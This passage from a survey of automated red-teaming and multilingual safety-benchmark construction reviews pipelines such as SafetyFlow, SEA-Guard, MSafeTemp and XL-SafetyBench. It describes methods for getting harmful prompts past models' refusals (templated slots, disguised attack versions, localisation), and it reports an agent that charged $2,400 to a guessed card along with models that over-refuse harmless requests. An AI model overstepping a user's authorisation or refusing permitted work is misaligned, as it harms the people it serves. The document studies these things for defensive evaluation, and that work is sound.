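The counts also don't show where most of the two million texts were removed. Filtration cut 69,436 prompts to 23,446, about a third of them. If it kept the same share in the run without deduplication, the 46,534 prompts left in that run must have come from a pool of about 140,000. Yet Zhu and colleagues say that nearly two million samples reached the deduplication step. Perhaps filtration was much stricter in the run without deduplication, since they use it to control the size of the benchmark. Without counts for each step, readers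 can't tell which kinds of text were removed, or at which step.

A separate test measured how stable four models' scores were as the benchmark grew or shrank. Small sets exaggerated the differences between models and gave unstable results, while large ones added repetition, so Zhu and colleagues settled on about 22,500 prompts. However, the smaller sets were also harder, because the filtration agent prioritizes prompts that defeat more models, so the test can't separate the effects of size and difficulty. It also doesn't show whether two complete runs of SafetyFlow would rank models in the same order. That would matter more to anyone planning to rebuild the benchmark regularly, which Zhu and colleagues present as one of its main uses. They report that building a set of 5,000 prompts takes about a day.

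The paper's abstract refers to 49 evaluated models, all of which are covered in the supplement, while the main text covers only 20. The text gives the average prompt length as about 20 characters, but the unit should be words. The ingestion agent removes anything shorter than 24 characters, and the table of prompt counts gives an average of 19.6 words.

### One prompt's path through SEA-Guard

*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequence of agents to make training data for safety classifiers, which screen a language model's prompts and responses. The data is not a test set, and the researchers say that correct labels matter more for training these classifiers than good writing.

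SafetyFlow starts with texts and sorts them into categories, whereas SEA-Guard writes prompts to meet a written requirement. Its prompt-writing agent also receives a persona and a language, because neighbouring countries can celebrate the same festival differently. In the paper's example, the new-year festival Songkran, people bathe Buddha images at the beginning in Myanmar and at the end in Thailand, so a prompt that follows Myanmar's order would be wrong for Thailand.

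Suppose that the system needs a harmless question about a Thai festival. An invented prompt on the Songkran theme would go through these steps:

1. A program fills in a template with one of 7 countries, 53 topics, 8 uses and 3 safety labels. Here it picks Thailand, festivals, a request for information and "safe".
2. The guideline agent expands this requirement into detailed instructions with examples. They might ask for questions about the order of the ceremonies.
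3. The prompt agent receives the guideline, a persona and the local language. As a Thai person aged 45 to 60, it might write, "I'm helping at our temple this Songkran, on which day do we bathe the Buddha image?" It returns the question in English and in Thai.
4. A paraphrasing agent rewords the prompt in both languages, and another agent rejects any version whose meaning has changed.
5. Three checking agents identify the prompt's country, topic and use. A labelling agent judges its safety by repeated votes.
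6. Four language models answer the prompt, and a labelling agent judges each answer.

The program in step 1 favours whatever the dataset lacks. For countries, the rule is

$$P(C=c) \propto \frac{1}{\text{freq}(c)}$$

where freq(c) is how often country c has come up so far. If Thailand has 300 entries and Myanmar has 100, the program is three times as likely to pick Myanmar next. It then chooses the topic, the use and the label in the same way.

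The six personas are a foreigner who lives in or is visiting the country and one local from each of five generations, the youngest aged 6 to 12. Using each persona in two languages gives 12 prompts per requirement before paraphrasing.

The system discards a prompt if its label or country doesn't match the requirement. It also discards a prompt if both the topic and the use are wrong, but keeps it if only one is wrong. Keeping these prompts is sensible for training data, but in a test set it would leave some prompts filed under the wrong topic.

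About a million samples per language pass these checks. A further step removes those whose labels a simple word-based classifier can predict with high confidence, leaving 870,000. Native speakers then review a small subset.

The checks could easily miss the Songkran mistake. Suppose the prompt agent writes a question that assumes the bathing opens the festival in Thailand. The country most associated with the prompt is still likely to be Thailand, the topic is still festivals, and the question is harmless. No agent checks whether the custom is described correctly. The country, topic and use checks also run only on the English version, and their results are copied to the Thai one, so they would miss any fault that appears only in the Thai.

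### A coordinator in place of a line

*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for computer-use agents, which are models that operate software for someone. Each of its 570 test cases consists of a user's instruction, a set of imitation software tools and a rule for judging what the tested model does. An orchestrator (a coordinating agent) divides the work among three other agents. One writes the instruction, another builds the tools and the third writes the judging rule. The orchestrator then combines their output into a draft.

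Experts read every draft and check that the tools work, that the rule captures the intended safety problem, and that the case isn't too easy. If a draft falls short, a reviewer sends the orchestrator a brief comment and the agents try again. SafetyFlow has no way to send a finished prompt back to the agents that made it.

The orchestrator in LPS-Bench runs its workers in sequence rather than in parallel, because each needs the previous one's output. In one test case, a manager asks for theatre tickets for "the product leads" and says to pay with the card used last time. The imitation tools return three groups with similar names and three saved cards, so a safe model should stop and ask which ones to use. Gemini 3 Pro asked, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed and charged $2,400 to a card nicknamed "CEO Office". If the tools had returned only one group and one card, there would have been little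 to ask about, and the judging rule would have penalised a model for reasonably going ahead without asking.

Parallel work suits items that don't depend on one another. *AgentAtlas* (2026) describes a set of 1,342 test items that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and labelled in parallel batches. The same model and a smaller one then judged whether to keep, revise or discard each item. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Matrix, a data-generation framework with no coordinator. Its agents pass messages to one another through queues, which makes it easier to add more agents.

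LPS-Bench has 570 cases, so reading every draft is feasible. SafetyFlow's prompt set is about 41 times as large, although its items are much simpler. Experts reviewed every LPS-Bench case, but the current public version still includes revisions to instructions, tools and judging rules made after a later audit. Chen and colleagues warn that such changes can affect the results.

### How an early error spreads

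Suppose SafetyFlow's categorisation agent files a privacy question under defamation. The generation agent then has one defamation text too many and one privacy text too few. The augmentation agent rephrases and translates the question, so one misfiled text can become eight. Deduplication checks only for similarity, and filtration checks whether the prompt is harmful and effective, so neither step rechecks the category. Every surviving copy then counts towards the wrong hazard score.

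Mistakes of this kind can be common even when the broad labels are right. *ATBench* (2026) reports a full human audit of 1,000 machine-generated records of agents' actions, half of them unsafe. After automatic filtering, the auditors switched only five labels between safe and unsafe. But they made 165 corrections to the finer labels in 129 records, about a quarter of the unsafe ones. Such records may be harder to classify than single prompts.

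SEA-Guard is better protected in one respect, because its checking agents compare each prompt with the original requirement rather than the previous agent's output, so they can catch some mistakes in the guideline. Tasawong and colleagues publish a sample guideline for writing "sensitive" prompts about religious food rules in Singapore. It defines three levels of sensitivity, but its example of the highest level is a polite request for a buffet dish that respects Buddhist diets. A prompt agent that copied this example would write harmless questions, and the labelling agent would have to catch the mismatch.

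This type of check cannot catch a fault in the requirement itself. SEA-Guard's list of 53 topics includes "Muslims" but no other religious group. The checking agents use the same list, so they would treat the resulting imbalance as correct.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such shared faults do the most damage. The researchers planted factual errors in six arrangements of question-answering agents. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the underlying model, when the error was in the input that all the agents shared, but by only about 2 to 4 points when it entered at a single agent. Answering questions is a different task from writing prompts, but a hazard taxonomy is also an input that every later agent relies on.

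Errors can also become harder to detect as agents build on them. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, had four agents write financial reports in sequence and changed 346 figures in the first agent's output. The second agent used the figures in calculations, the third turned them into prose and the fourth reviewed the text. GPT-4o, without access to the correct figures, detected 72.0% of the errors after the first agent and 50.9% after the last.

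Singh and Pawar then compared places to put a check. With no check, 60.7% of the errors survived to the final report. A check at the end left 58.4%, and checks after every agent left 16.2%. The first check did most of the work. It caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. If we treat the checks as independent and multiply the shares that they missed, we get

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106$$

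or 10.6%, somewhat below the measured rate.

This comparison understates how useful a final check would be for a prompt set. In Singh and Pawar's design, the final check could find errors but nothing could then correct them, whereas a prompt generator can discard a bad prompt. Their checks also compared numbers with a reference copy, and no such copy exists for judging whether a question belongs under privacy. The advice to check early still makes sense. In SafetyFlow, that would mean reviewing a sample of categories before the augmentation agent multiplies them.

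Adding a reviewing agent may not stop an error from spreading. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested six agent frameworks by planting an error in the first agent's instructions. In five of them, the error reached every agent, including in set-ups with a reviewer or quality-control role. A reviewer that receives only the finished text and the same mistaken instructions has little basis for objecting.

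### What splitting the work gains

One argument for splitting the work is that a model does a simple job better than a complicated one. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of language models, warns that a task the generating model can't do in one attempt becomes a source of biased data. It recommends breaking up the task or using a stronger model.

Tasawong and colleagues make a related case for the guideline agent. If r is the requirement, g a guideline and x a prompt, then writing the guideline first gives

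$$p(x \mid r) = \sum_g p(x \mid g)\, p(g \mid r)$$

Different guidelines lead to different kinds of prompt, so the results should be more varied than if the model worked from a one-line requirement. But if the guideline agent writes nearly the same text each time, the extra step adds almost no variety. Tasawong and colleagues acknowledge that greater variety isn't guaranteed, and they don't measure it. They also argue that the prompt-writing model refuses less often with a guideline, but give no figures.

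Separate agents also make faults easier to trace because they produce intermediate outputs to compare, which a single long instruction does not. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function and tried to identify that agent from changes in the agents' inputs and outputs. Their method identified the disabled agent 77% of the time, against 43% for a simpler comparison.

Despite these gains, each handover between agents can introduce errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that, on general tasks, teams of agents had error rates about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as a single agent's. Teams with a verification step contained errors better than teams whose members worked independently.

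Results for generating data are more favourable. In *A Strategic Coordination Framework of Small LLMs Matches Large LLMs* (2025), small models take turns as generator, reviewer and adjudicator, with the adjudicator settling disagreements between reviewers. Together they matched larger models. This is a good reason to use several small models together, but it doesn't show whether a single model does better when its work is split into parts, because the comparison changes both the size of the model and how the work is divided.

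None of the three systems in this section has been tested in a way that isolates how much dividing the work among agents improves red-teaming prompts. SafetyFlow's ablations remove a whole step, so they show whether deduplication is useful, not whether it needs its own agent. A direct test would run the same model with the same hazard taxonomy, seed prompts, tools and computing budget, once with a single long instruction and once with separate agents. It would then compare defect rates, as judged by people who didn't know which version produced each prompt.

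SafetyFlow would also need a comparison with a conventional script. Its tools make the agents follow fixed routines, which Zhu and colleagues found greatly improved the success rate. A script could call the same translation, embedding and judge models in the same order, without agents writing the code or introducing new bugs from one run to the next.

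## How prompts are made in many languages

SEA-Guard's prompt agent writes each question in both English and a local language. But most published red-teaming prompts are in English, so developers who need a Thai or Yoruba prompt set often start from an English one and decide how much of it to keep.

They can translate the prompt, translate a template and refill its gaps, or adapt the prompt to the local culture, which is called localisation. They can also ignore the English and write in the target language from the start. Here is what each method might do with a harmless question, "How do I cook for ten people at Thanksgiving?", for a German prompt set:

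| Method | German result, in English | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the prompt | How do I cook for ten people at Thanksgiving? | The whole request | Local relevance, since few Germans celebrate Thanksgiving |
| Translate a template and refill it | How do I cook for ten people on St Martin's Day? | The sentence around the gap | Variety, and sometimes the fit between sentence and filler |
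| Adapt to local culture | How do I roast a St Martin's goose for ten in a small oven? | The underlying aim | An exact match with other languages |
| Write in German | How much white asparagus do I need for ten guests? | Local subjects and phrasing | Any counterpart in other languages |

Prompts further down the table are more local but harder to compare across languages. If a model fails more often in German than in Korean, developers can attribute the difference to language only if the requests were the same in both.

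### Translating English prompts

Amazon's MM-ART, described in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025), relies entirely on translation to hold five-turn conversations with a target model in different languages. One language model writes every prompt in English. Amazon Translate converts each prompt into the language being tested and translates the target model's replies back into English, so the prompt-writing model works only in English. Singhania and colleagues chose this design because models wrote worse prompts in other languages and earlier research had found that machine translation weakened attacks only slightly.

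The tests covered six models, all from 2024. On average, 40.9% of English conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. The figure was 44.7% in Spanish, 48.5% in French, 53.0% in German, 59.0% in Arabic, 65.8% in Hindi and 71.1% in Japanese. The paper gives an average of 68.5% for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, but that figure leaves out Arabic. The average for all three is 65.3%. Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better in Spanish and French than in English, and Mistral Large 2 did slightly better in Spanish.

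The judge model reads only the English record of each conversation, which contains the original prompt. If Amazon Translate mistranslates a prompt, that record does not show that the target model received something different.

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 45,000 items in 12 languages. Ning and colleagues checked samples of the Bengali and Malay prompts. When a model simply translated the English, 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay ones had errors. Some of these may have been failures to localise the prompts, which was also an aim. Ning and colleagues then had a model score each translation against the needs of a safety test and rewrite the poor ones. Error rates fell to 12% for Bengali and 3% for Malay. Human annotators also corrected the prompts, and it isn't clear whether the lower rates include their work.

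Even a perfect translation carries over only what the English prompts contain. Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, searched the 80,587 prompts in twelve English safety datasets for 20 terms tied to crime and abuse in Bangladesh. They found a single match, "dowry". "Methamphetamine" appeared 290 times, but *yaba*, the local name for pills that contain it, never appeared.

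### Refilling a translated template

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, ETH Zurich, 2026) introduces MSafeTemp, a collection of prompts made from templates. The researchers wanted to cover many languages without hiring writers for each, but models with safety training often refuse to translate, paraphrase or adapt a harmful prompt.

Templates reduce these refusals because the harm in a prompt usually depends on a few specific phrases. Without them, the rest is an ordinary sentence with gaps, which a model will translate. The model still has to handle harmful phrases when it fills the gaps, so some refusals may remain. The process has six steps:

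1. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, finds the words that make the prompt harmful and replaces them with typed slots, which are labelled gaps such as "illicit substance".
2. A judge model checks that the template makes sense on its own.
3. Gemma translates the text around the slots. The judge checks the language, the quality of the translation and the position of the slots.
4. Gemma adds two paraphrases, making three templates for each seed prompt in each language.
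5. Gemma fills the slots with generic harmful phrases, harmless ones or local ones.
6. The judge checks the finished prompts.

The local phrases come from a "cultural card", a list of relevant groups, organisations, events, concepts and institutions. Gemma writes one card per language and another model checks it. Countries that share a language also share a card, so the Spanish card has to serve both Spain and Mexico.

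The Thanksgiving question shows what can go right and wrong. Here the festival stands in for the harmful phrase:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Seed prompt | How do I cook for ten people at Thanksgiving? |
| Template | How do I cook for ten people at FESTIVAL? |
| German template | Wie koche ich an FESTIVAL für zehn Leute? |
| Generic filler | Wie koche ich an einem Feiertag für zehn Leute? (on a public holiday) |
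| Local filler | Wie koche ich an Sankt Martin für zehn Leute? (on St Martin's Day) |

If the card also lists the Oktoberfest, "an" has to become "beim". MSafeTemp lets Gemma make this kind of change to the grammar and wording around a local filler. But the question would still be odd, because visitors to the Oktoberfest generally buy their food there. The judge is supposed to reject a filler that doesn't suit its sentence.

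The harmless fillers produce prompts for measuring over-refusal. For example, a template about how to kill something could take "a Python process". But an ordinary filler doesn't always make a prompt harmless, and human raters disputed many of the harmless labels.

For the training part of MSafeTemp, Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 2,500 seed prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, and held out those from 500 of the seeds for testing. For the evaluation-only part, they expanded 200 HarmBench prompts into 216,486 in 60 languages. Each template gets five sets of harmful fillers, so one seed can produce 15 generic harmful prompts per language, or 900 across all 60. The evaluation set therefore has many wordings and languages but only 200 original requests behind them. Only 9,463 of its prompts, about 4%, are localised.

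These are the attack success rates on both test sets, in per cent. "English" means the original seed prompts, and the other columns are averages across languages.

| Target model | HarmBench: English | Translated | Localised | WildGuardMix: English | Translated | Localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
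| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

Olmo gave no unsafe answers to the 200 English HarmBench prompts, so an English test would have missed its weakness. Llama, by contrast, did worst in English on both sets. Gemma also did worse in English on HarmBench, but its 6.5% rate of unsafe answers represents only 13 prompts, so chance could explain the gap. GPT-OSS had low rates of unsafe answers in every column but refused 32% of the harmless counterparts on HarmBench and 45% on WildGuardMix.

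The translated prompts differ from the English ones in their fillers as well as their language. If a filler is milder than the original phrase, the model will look safer in translation. The translated and localised prompts match more closely because they share templates and languages. In paired comparisons of seven models, localised prompts succeeded less often than translated ones against five models on HarmBench and six on WildGuardMix.

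Neuwinger and colleagues value localised prompts because they find different failures. With the wording held fixed, generic and local fillers broke the models about equally often, but not on the same requests. If A is the set of requests that succeed with generic fillers and B the set that succeed with local ones, the overlap is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

and it came to between 0.40 and 0.45. For example, if each kind of filler succeeded on 60 requests and 35 were the same, J would be 35/85, or 0.41.

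Cultural differences may not fully explain that low overlap. Results also varied a lot between fillers of the same template, and testing only one filler per template missed about half of the templates that could draw an unsafe answer. Two sets of generic fillers might therefore produce different results nearly as often as a generic set and a local one.

The corpus also works as training data. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B on it reduced the attack success rate on multilingual HarmBench prompts from 21.5% to 4.3%, but raised the over-refusal rate from 2.7% to 28.4%. A further round of training brought over-refusal down to 19.8%.

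### Adapting prompts to local culture

*CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) also replaces parts of an English prompt with slots, but keeps less of the original sentence. Its "semantic mold" lists what a prompt in a given hazard category must contain, such as an act and a target, and what it may contain, such as a method or circumstance. A model then writes a new sentence around local content. For the Korean benchmark, this content came from laws, court decisions, news sites and online forums.

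One study compared four kinds of Korean prompt, with 1,200 of each. On Llama 3.1 8B, attack success was 28.2% for direct translations, 31.9% for fixed templates with Korean names, 32.4% for prompts that GPT-4.1 adapted from its own knowledge, and 43.8% for CAGE. On Gemma 2 9B, fixed templates (9.3%) and GPT-4.1's adaptations (9.8%) were less successful than direct translations (14.6%), while CAGE reached 20.1%. Asking a model to adapt prompts from its own knowledge therefore doesn't reliably improve on translation.

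CAGE prompts are also more detailed, which might account for their success. To check, Kim and colleagues made generic and detailed prompts in both English and Korean:

| Target model | English, generic | English, detailed | Korean, generic | Korean, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.7% | 8.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.5% | 6.9% | 9.8% | 20.1% |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 13.6% | 21.9% | 18.1% | 23.1% |

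Adding detail to the prompts made Llama safer in English but less safe in Korean. Kim and colleagues attribute the 35-point gap between its results on detailed English and Korean prompts to a lack of cultural knowledge, noting that EXAONE, a Korean model, shows a gap of only about one point. But the two sets of prompts differ in language as well as culture, so Llama may instead have weaker safety training in Korean. Testing detailed prompts about Korea written in English would help separate the two explanations.

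Choi, Lim and Kim (2026), in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, applied the method to Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. They made 500 translated and 500 adapted prompts per language from the same seeds. The adapted prompts succeeded more often than the translated ones against all four target models in all four languages, by 9.3 percentage points on average.

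Part of that gain may come from better quality control. Experts reviewed the adapted prompts for naturalness and intent, but the paper describes no such review of the translations, some of which seem to have been poor. When GPT-4.1 rated how well each prompt targeted its hazard, the translated Japanese prompts on toxic language scored 0.56 out of 5, compared with 4.73 for the Korean ones. Either the Japanese translations or their scores were faulty. If the prompts missed their hazard, they would draw few unsafe answers from any model.

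Localising prompts raised attack success in Choi, Lim and Kim's study but lowered it for most models in MSafeTemp. This may be because the studies tested different models and changed the prompts in different ways. Choi, Lim and Kim compared rewritten prompts full of researched local detail with translations that kept their English setting. In MSafeTemp, Neuwinger and colleagues mostly swapped a generic phrase for a local one, and a well-known local name may make a harmful request easier to recognise. Attack success is a poor measure of localisation, since a prompt can represent a country's real risks well and still be easy to refuse.

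People can also do this work without models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) describes a Korean benchmark translated by native speakers. They directly translated the prompts that didn't depend on culture. For the rest, they identified American references, translated the prompts, replaced the references with Korean equivalents and translated the results back into English as a check. The project barred contributors from using AI tools to write or evaluate prompts. It started from 1,235 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, far fewer than MSafeTemp's 216,486 evaluation prompts.

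### Starting from local harms

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts with the country instead of an English prompt. Its 5,500 test cases cover ten countries, each paired with one language. Each country has 450 harmful prompts and 100 tests of cultural awareness.

The harmful prompts cover five categories. Each category has five subcategories that all countries share and five that are specific to the country. A model with web search looks for the specific ones in local laws, reported incidents and social problems. In South Korea, for example, it found fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit in place of monthly rent. The selection process narrows the candidates in stages:

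1. The model proposes ten local subcategories per category, and another model checks them. They repeat this up to three times to get seven good candidates.
2. Two native speakers rank the candidates, and the best five go forward.
3. A model writes 16 harmful requests in the local language for each of the 50 subcategories, and a judge model keeps the best four.
4. The native speakers choose three of the four, which gives 150 requests per country.
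5. An automated attacker turns each request into three disguised versions, keeping those that succeed against one of three test models.

At step 4, native speakers choose from 200 requests per country, which the models have narrowed down from a pool of 800. This saves the reviewers a lot of reading, but they never see good local requests that the judge model wrongly rejected.

The cultural tests hide a local taboo in an ordinary task. In one Turkish case, the user's plans include throwing away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. A good response mentions the problem even though the user didn't ask about it. Ten leading models recognised 83.2% of such problems when the user asked about them directly, but only 49.9% when they were a minor detail in a longer request.

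Attack success varied widely between these models, averaging 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 18.1% for Qwen3.5 397B, 43.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47.1% for GPT-5.4 and 98.8% for Mistral Large 3. The prompts had already worked on other models, so these rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary requests succeed. By country, the average ranged from 34.5% in the United States to 57.0% in the United Arab Emirates, but each country has different prompts, so the UAE's may simply have been more effective. Resistance to attacks also didn't guarantee cultural awareness. Grok 4.20 had a below-average attack success rate of 30.6% but detected only 25.4% of the cultural problems.

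*LinguaSafe* collects some of its native material from forums and social media, which preserves the way people really write. But Ning and colleagues used safety classifiers to pick out the harmful items, so any local harm that the classifiers didn't flag would be missing.

### How register changes the result

Even within one language, the same request can be written in different registers, such as those of a newspaper article, an official letter or a text to a friend. Islam and colleagues tested the effect of register with a Bengali benchmark called BanglaSafe. A native speaker wrote 309 of its prompts from court reports, news and charities' files. Four Claude Opus 4.7 agents wrote the other 570 by writing each of 114 cases in five forms, two in English and three in Bengali.

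The team first produced one case for each of 17 harm categories in all five forms and reviewed these 85 prompts. It then divided the categories among the four agents, which worked in parallel. Native speakers read every generated prompt and revised or discarded the faulty ones, so the human review was not light.

Eighteen models answered all 879 prompts. A judge model rated a response partly harmful if it named tactics or sources without giving specific instructions, and fully harmful if it gave specific instructions.

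| Form of the prompt | Partly or fully harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English, direct question | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English, from a researcher | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Bengali, newspaper style | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Bengali, casual and mixed with English | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| Bengali, official style | 55.7% | 14.0% |

Newspaper-style Bengali did worse than casual Bengali on both measures. In matched pairs, the gap on the broader measure was 17 percentage points, compared with 13 between direct English and newspaper-style Bengali. But on the stricter measure, direct English drew more harmful responses than any form of Bengali. So whether Bengali looks more dangerous than English depends on how the judge counts partial answers.

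The newspaper-style and casual prompts differed in task as well as register. The newspaper-style prompts were framed as reporting, while the casual ones asked for personal help, often in an emergency. Islam and colleagues read 200 of the unsafe responses to the newspaper-style prompts and found that 97% took the form of a news article. The task may have affected the models' responses more than the formal language did. A casual request for a news article and a formal request for personal help would test this.

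The generated prompts also drew partly or fully harmful responses more often than the natively written ones (56.9% against 47.6%). The native set has a higher proportion of casual prompts, but based on the average rates in the table, this would explain less than half a percentage point of the gap.

A generator that writes every Bengali prompt in one register could make a model look much safer or more dangerous than it would in another register. Translating prompts from English adds to this risk, because an English sentence doesn't determine which Bengali register to use.

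### When a fault looks like safety or danger

A badly translated prompt, like a mislabelled one, can move the attack success rate in either direction. Let f be the share of faulty prompts, a the attack success rate on sound prompts and b the rate on faulty ones. The measured rate is

$$\text{ASR} = (1-f)\,a + f\,b$$

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of valid prompts, but 30% of the prompts in the test set are faulty. If the faulty prompts are nonsense and never draw an unsafe answer, the measured rate is 14%, and the model looks safer than it is.

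If the translations are fluent but have lost the words that made the requests harmful, the prompts are now harmless but still labeled harmful. A judge that reads the English originals may then count the model's answers as successful attacks. If it does so for 60% of the faulty prompts, the measured attack success rate is 32%.

A clumsy translation can also spoil an over-refusal test, for example by turning a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a snake.

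A target model that doesn't understand the language can produce the same misleading results even when the prompt is perfect. To separate this failure from refusal, Choi and colleagues divide XL-SafetyBench responses into three groups. Unsafe responses count towards the attack success rate, and irrelevant or incoherent ones towards the neutral-safe rate. The rest are refusals in which the model recognises the harmful intent. For example, if two models each have an attack success rate of 10%, one with a neutral-safe rate of 2% knowingly refuses 88% of the prompts, while one with a neutral-safe rate of 60% knowingly refuses 30%.

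Among 27 models developed for particular countries, the attack success rate and the neutral-safe rate had a correlation of −0.81, so models with fewer unsafe answers tended to have more irrelevant ones. Choi and colleagues note that the correlation is partly structural. The shares of unsafe answers, neutral-safe answers and refusals must add up to 100%, so if every model refused the same share of prompts, any rise in one rate would mean an equal fall in the other.

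The individual results are more convincing. Seven of the local models had attack success rates below 35%, and four of those gave more irrelevant answers than real refusals. The French-English CroissantLLM had an attack success rate of 8.0%, but it scored close to chance on a general knowledge test, so its low rate shows little about its safety.

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers but little text for training models. They wrote or adapted 400 English prompts about harms in Nigeria. A linguist corrected machine translations into Yoruba, and a native speaker translated the prompts into Nigerian Pidgin without machine help. Native speakers then rated a sample of responses from six models, most of them released in 2024 or earlier. The sample works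 out to 120 per model in each language.

| Target model | Attack success: English | Yoruba | Pidgin | Comprehension: English | Yoruba | Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 68% | 28% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 50% | 72% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 74% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 82% | 8% | 50% |
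| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 99% | 8% | 87% |

Qwen3 32B had the lowest attack success rate in Yoruba, but this is weak evidence of safety because it understood only 8% of the prompts and refused just 1%. The evidence is stronger for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which understood 92% of the prompts and had a 6% attack success rate. GPT-4o mini shows a real weakness, because it refused 47% of English prompts but only 1% of Yoruba ones, even though it understood most of the Yoruba.

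The comprehension scores also have problems. GPT-4o mini was scored as understanding only half of the English prompts, which is hard to believe. The annotators may have marked some of its many refusals as failures to understand, although they didn't do this with Gemini's. Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate in Yoruba is higher than its comprehension rate, so some responses must have counted as harmful without showing understanding. The model sometimes repeated the prompt word for word, and a repeated insult might look like a harmful answer.

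A low comprehension score also doesn't show whether the problem lies in the model or the prompt, since either can lead to irrelevant answers. Running a stronger model on the same prompts can help distinguish the two. The leading models in XL-SafetyBench had neutral-safe rates close to zero, and Gemini understood nearly all the Yoruba prompts, so most of the wording in both sets must have been intelligible. But a strong model can often guess what a clumsy sentence means, so this check will miss prompts that are understandable but unlike anything a native speaker would write.

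## Automatic quality checks and their errors

In most of these systems, programs and language models do nearly all the checking. They label the prompts, judge their quality, and remove duplicates and prompts that have no effect. A model tends to repeat the same mistake on similar prompts, whereas a tired human reviewer makes scattered ones. The model's errors can therefore affect all the prompts of one kind without being noticed.

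### Labelling by repeated votes

SEA-Guard's labels come from a model that votes with itself. Tasawong and colleagues chose this method because a model that reasons only once about a culturally sensitive prompt is often overconfident. Their labelling model reasons about each prompt ten times, with some randomness in each pass, and picks one of five labels each time. The labels run from Safe through Safe-Sensitive, Sensitive and Sensitive-Harmful to Harmful, and their severity scores rise from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. If label c has severity s and receives n of the ten votes, the harmfulness score of prompt x is

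$$h(x) = \sum_{c} s_c \cdot \frac{n_c}{10}$$

A score below 0.33 makes the prompt "Safe", a score above 0.66 makes it "Harmful", and anything between is "Sensitive".

Suppose a prompt gets four votes for Sensitive, three for Sensitive-Harmful and three for Harmful. Its score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.725, so its final label is Harmful, even though Sensitive got the most votes. The average can also hide disagreement. Five votes for Safe and five for Harmful give 0.5, the same score as ten votes for Sensitive. A developer with time to read only a few prompts would benefit from starting with those that split the vote, but the final label doesn't identify them.

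More votes help, up to a point. Tasawong and colleagues tested the method on a human-labelled benchmark, using a score that reaches 100 when the labeller ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one.

| Passes | All cultural prompts (average) | Harder prompts in Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8 | 62.7 |
| 5 | 82.0 | 63.6 |
| 10 | 82.7 | 65.4 |
| 20 | 82.7 | 64.9 |
| 40 | 83.2 | 66.5 |

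Going from one pass to ten raised the score by about three points. Quadrupling the work after that added half a point on average, and the score on the harder prompts stayed far below 100.

Repeated voting removes random errors but not consistent ones. In a simplified case with two labels, if each pass has a 70% chance of being right about a prompt, at least six of the ten votes will be right 85% of the time. If each pass has only a 30% chance, that figure drops to 5%, which is worse than a single pass. If the model is always wrong about a prompt, all ten votes will be wrong, and the unanimous result will look certain. Tasawong and colleagues report that leading safety classifiers failed to block a request that assumes all Indonesians are Muslim. A labelling model with the same gap would label that request safe all ten times.

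### Judging whether a prompt is sound

Labels cover only harm, so other judge models check whether a prompt makes sense, fits its category and reads naturally. Neuwinger and colleagues found two faults in the judges they used for early versions of MSafeTemp.

One judge sometimes described a prompt as harmful in its reasoning and then returned the opposite verdict. This reversal caused most of the early rejections, so the system discarded prompts that the judge had found suitable. Neuwinger and colleagues now ask for a separate yes or no on each criterion, such as whether the prompt is harmful and whether it keeps the original framing. Ordinary code combines the answers, so the model no longer gives an overall verdict that could contradict them.

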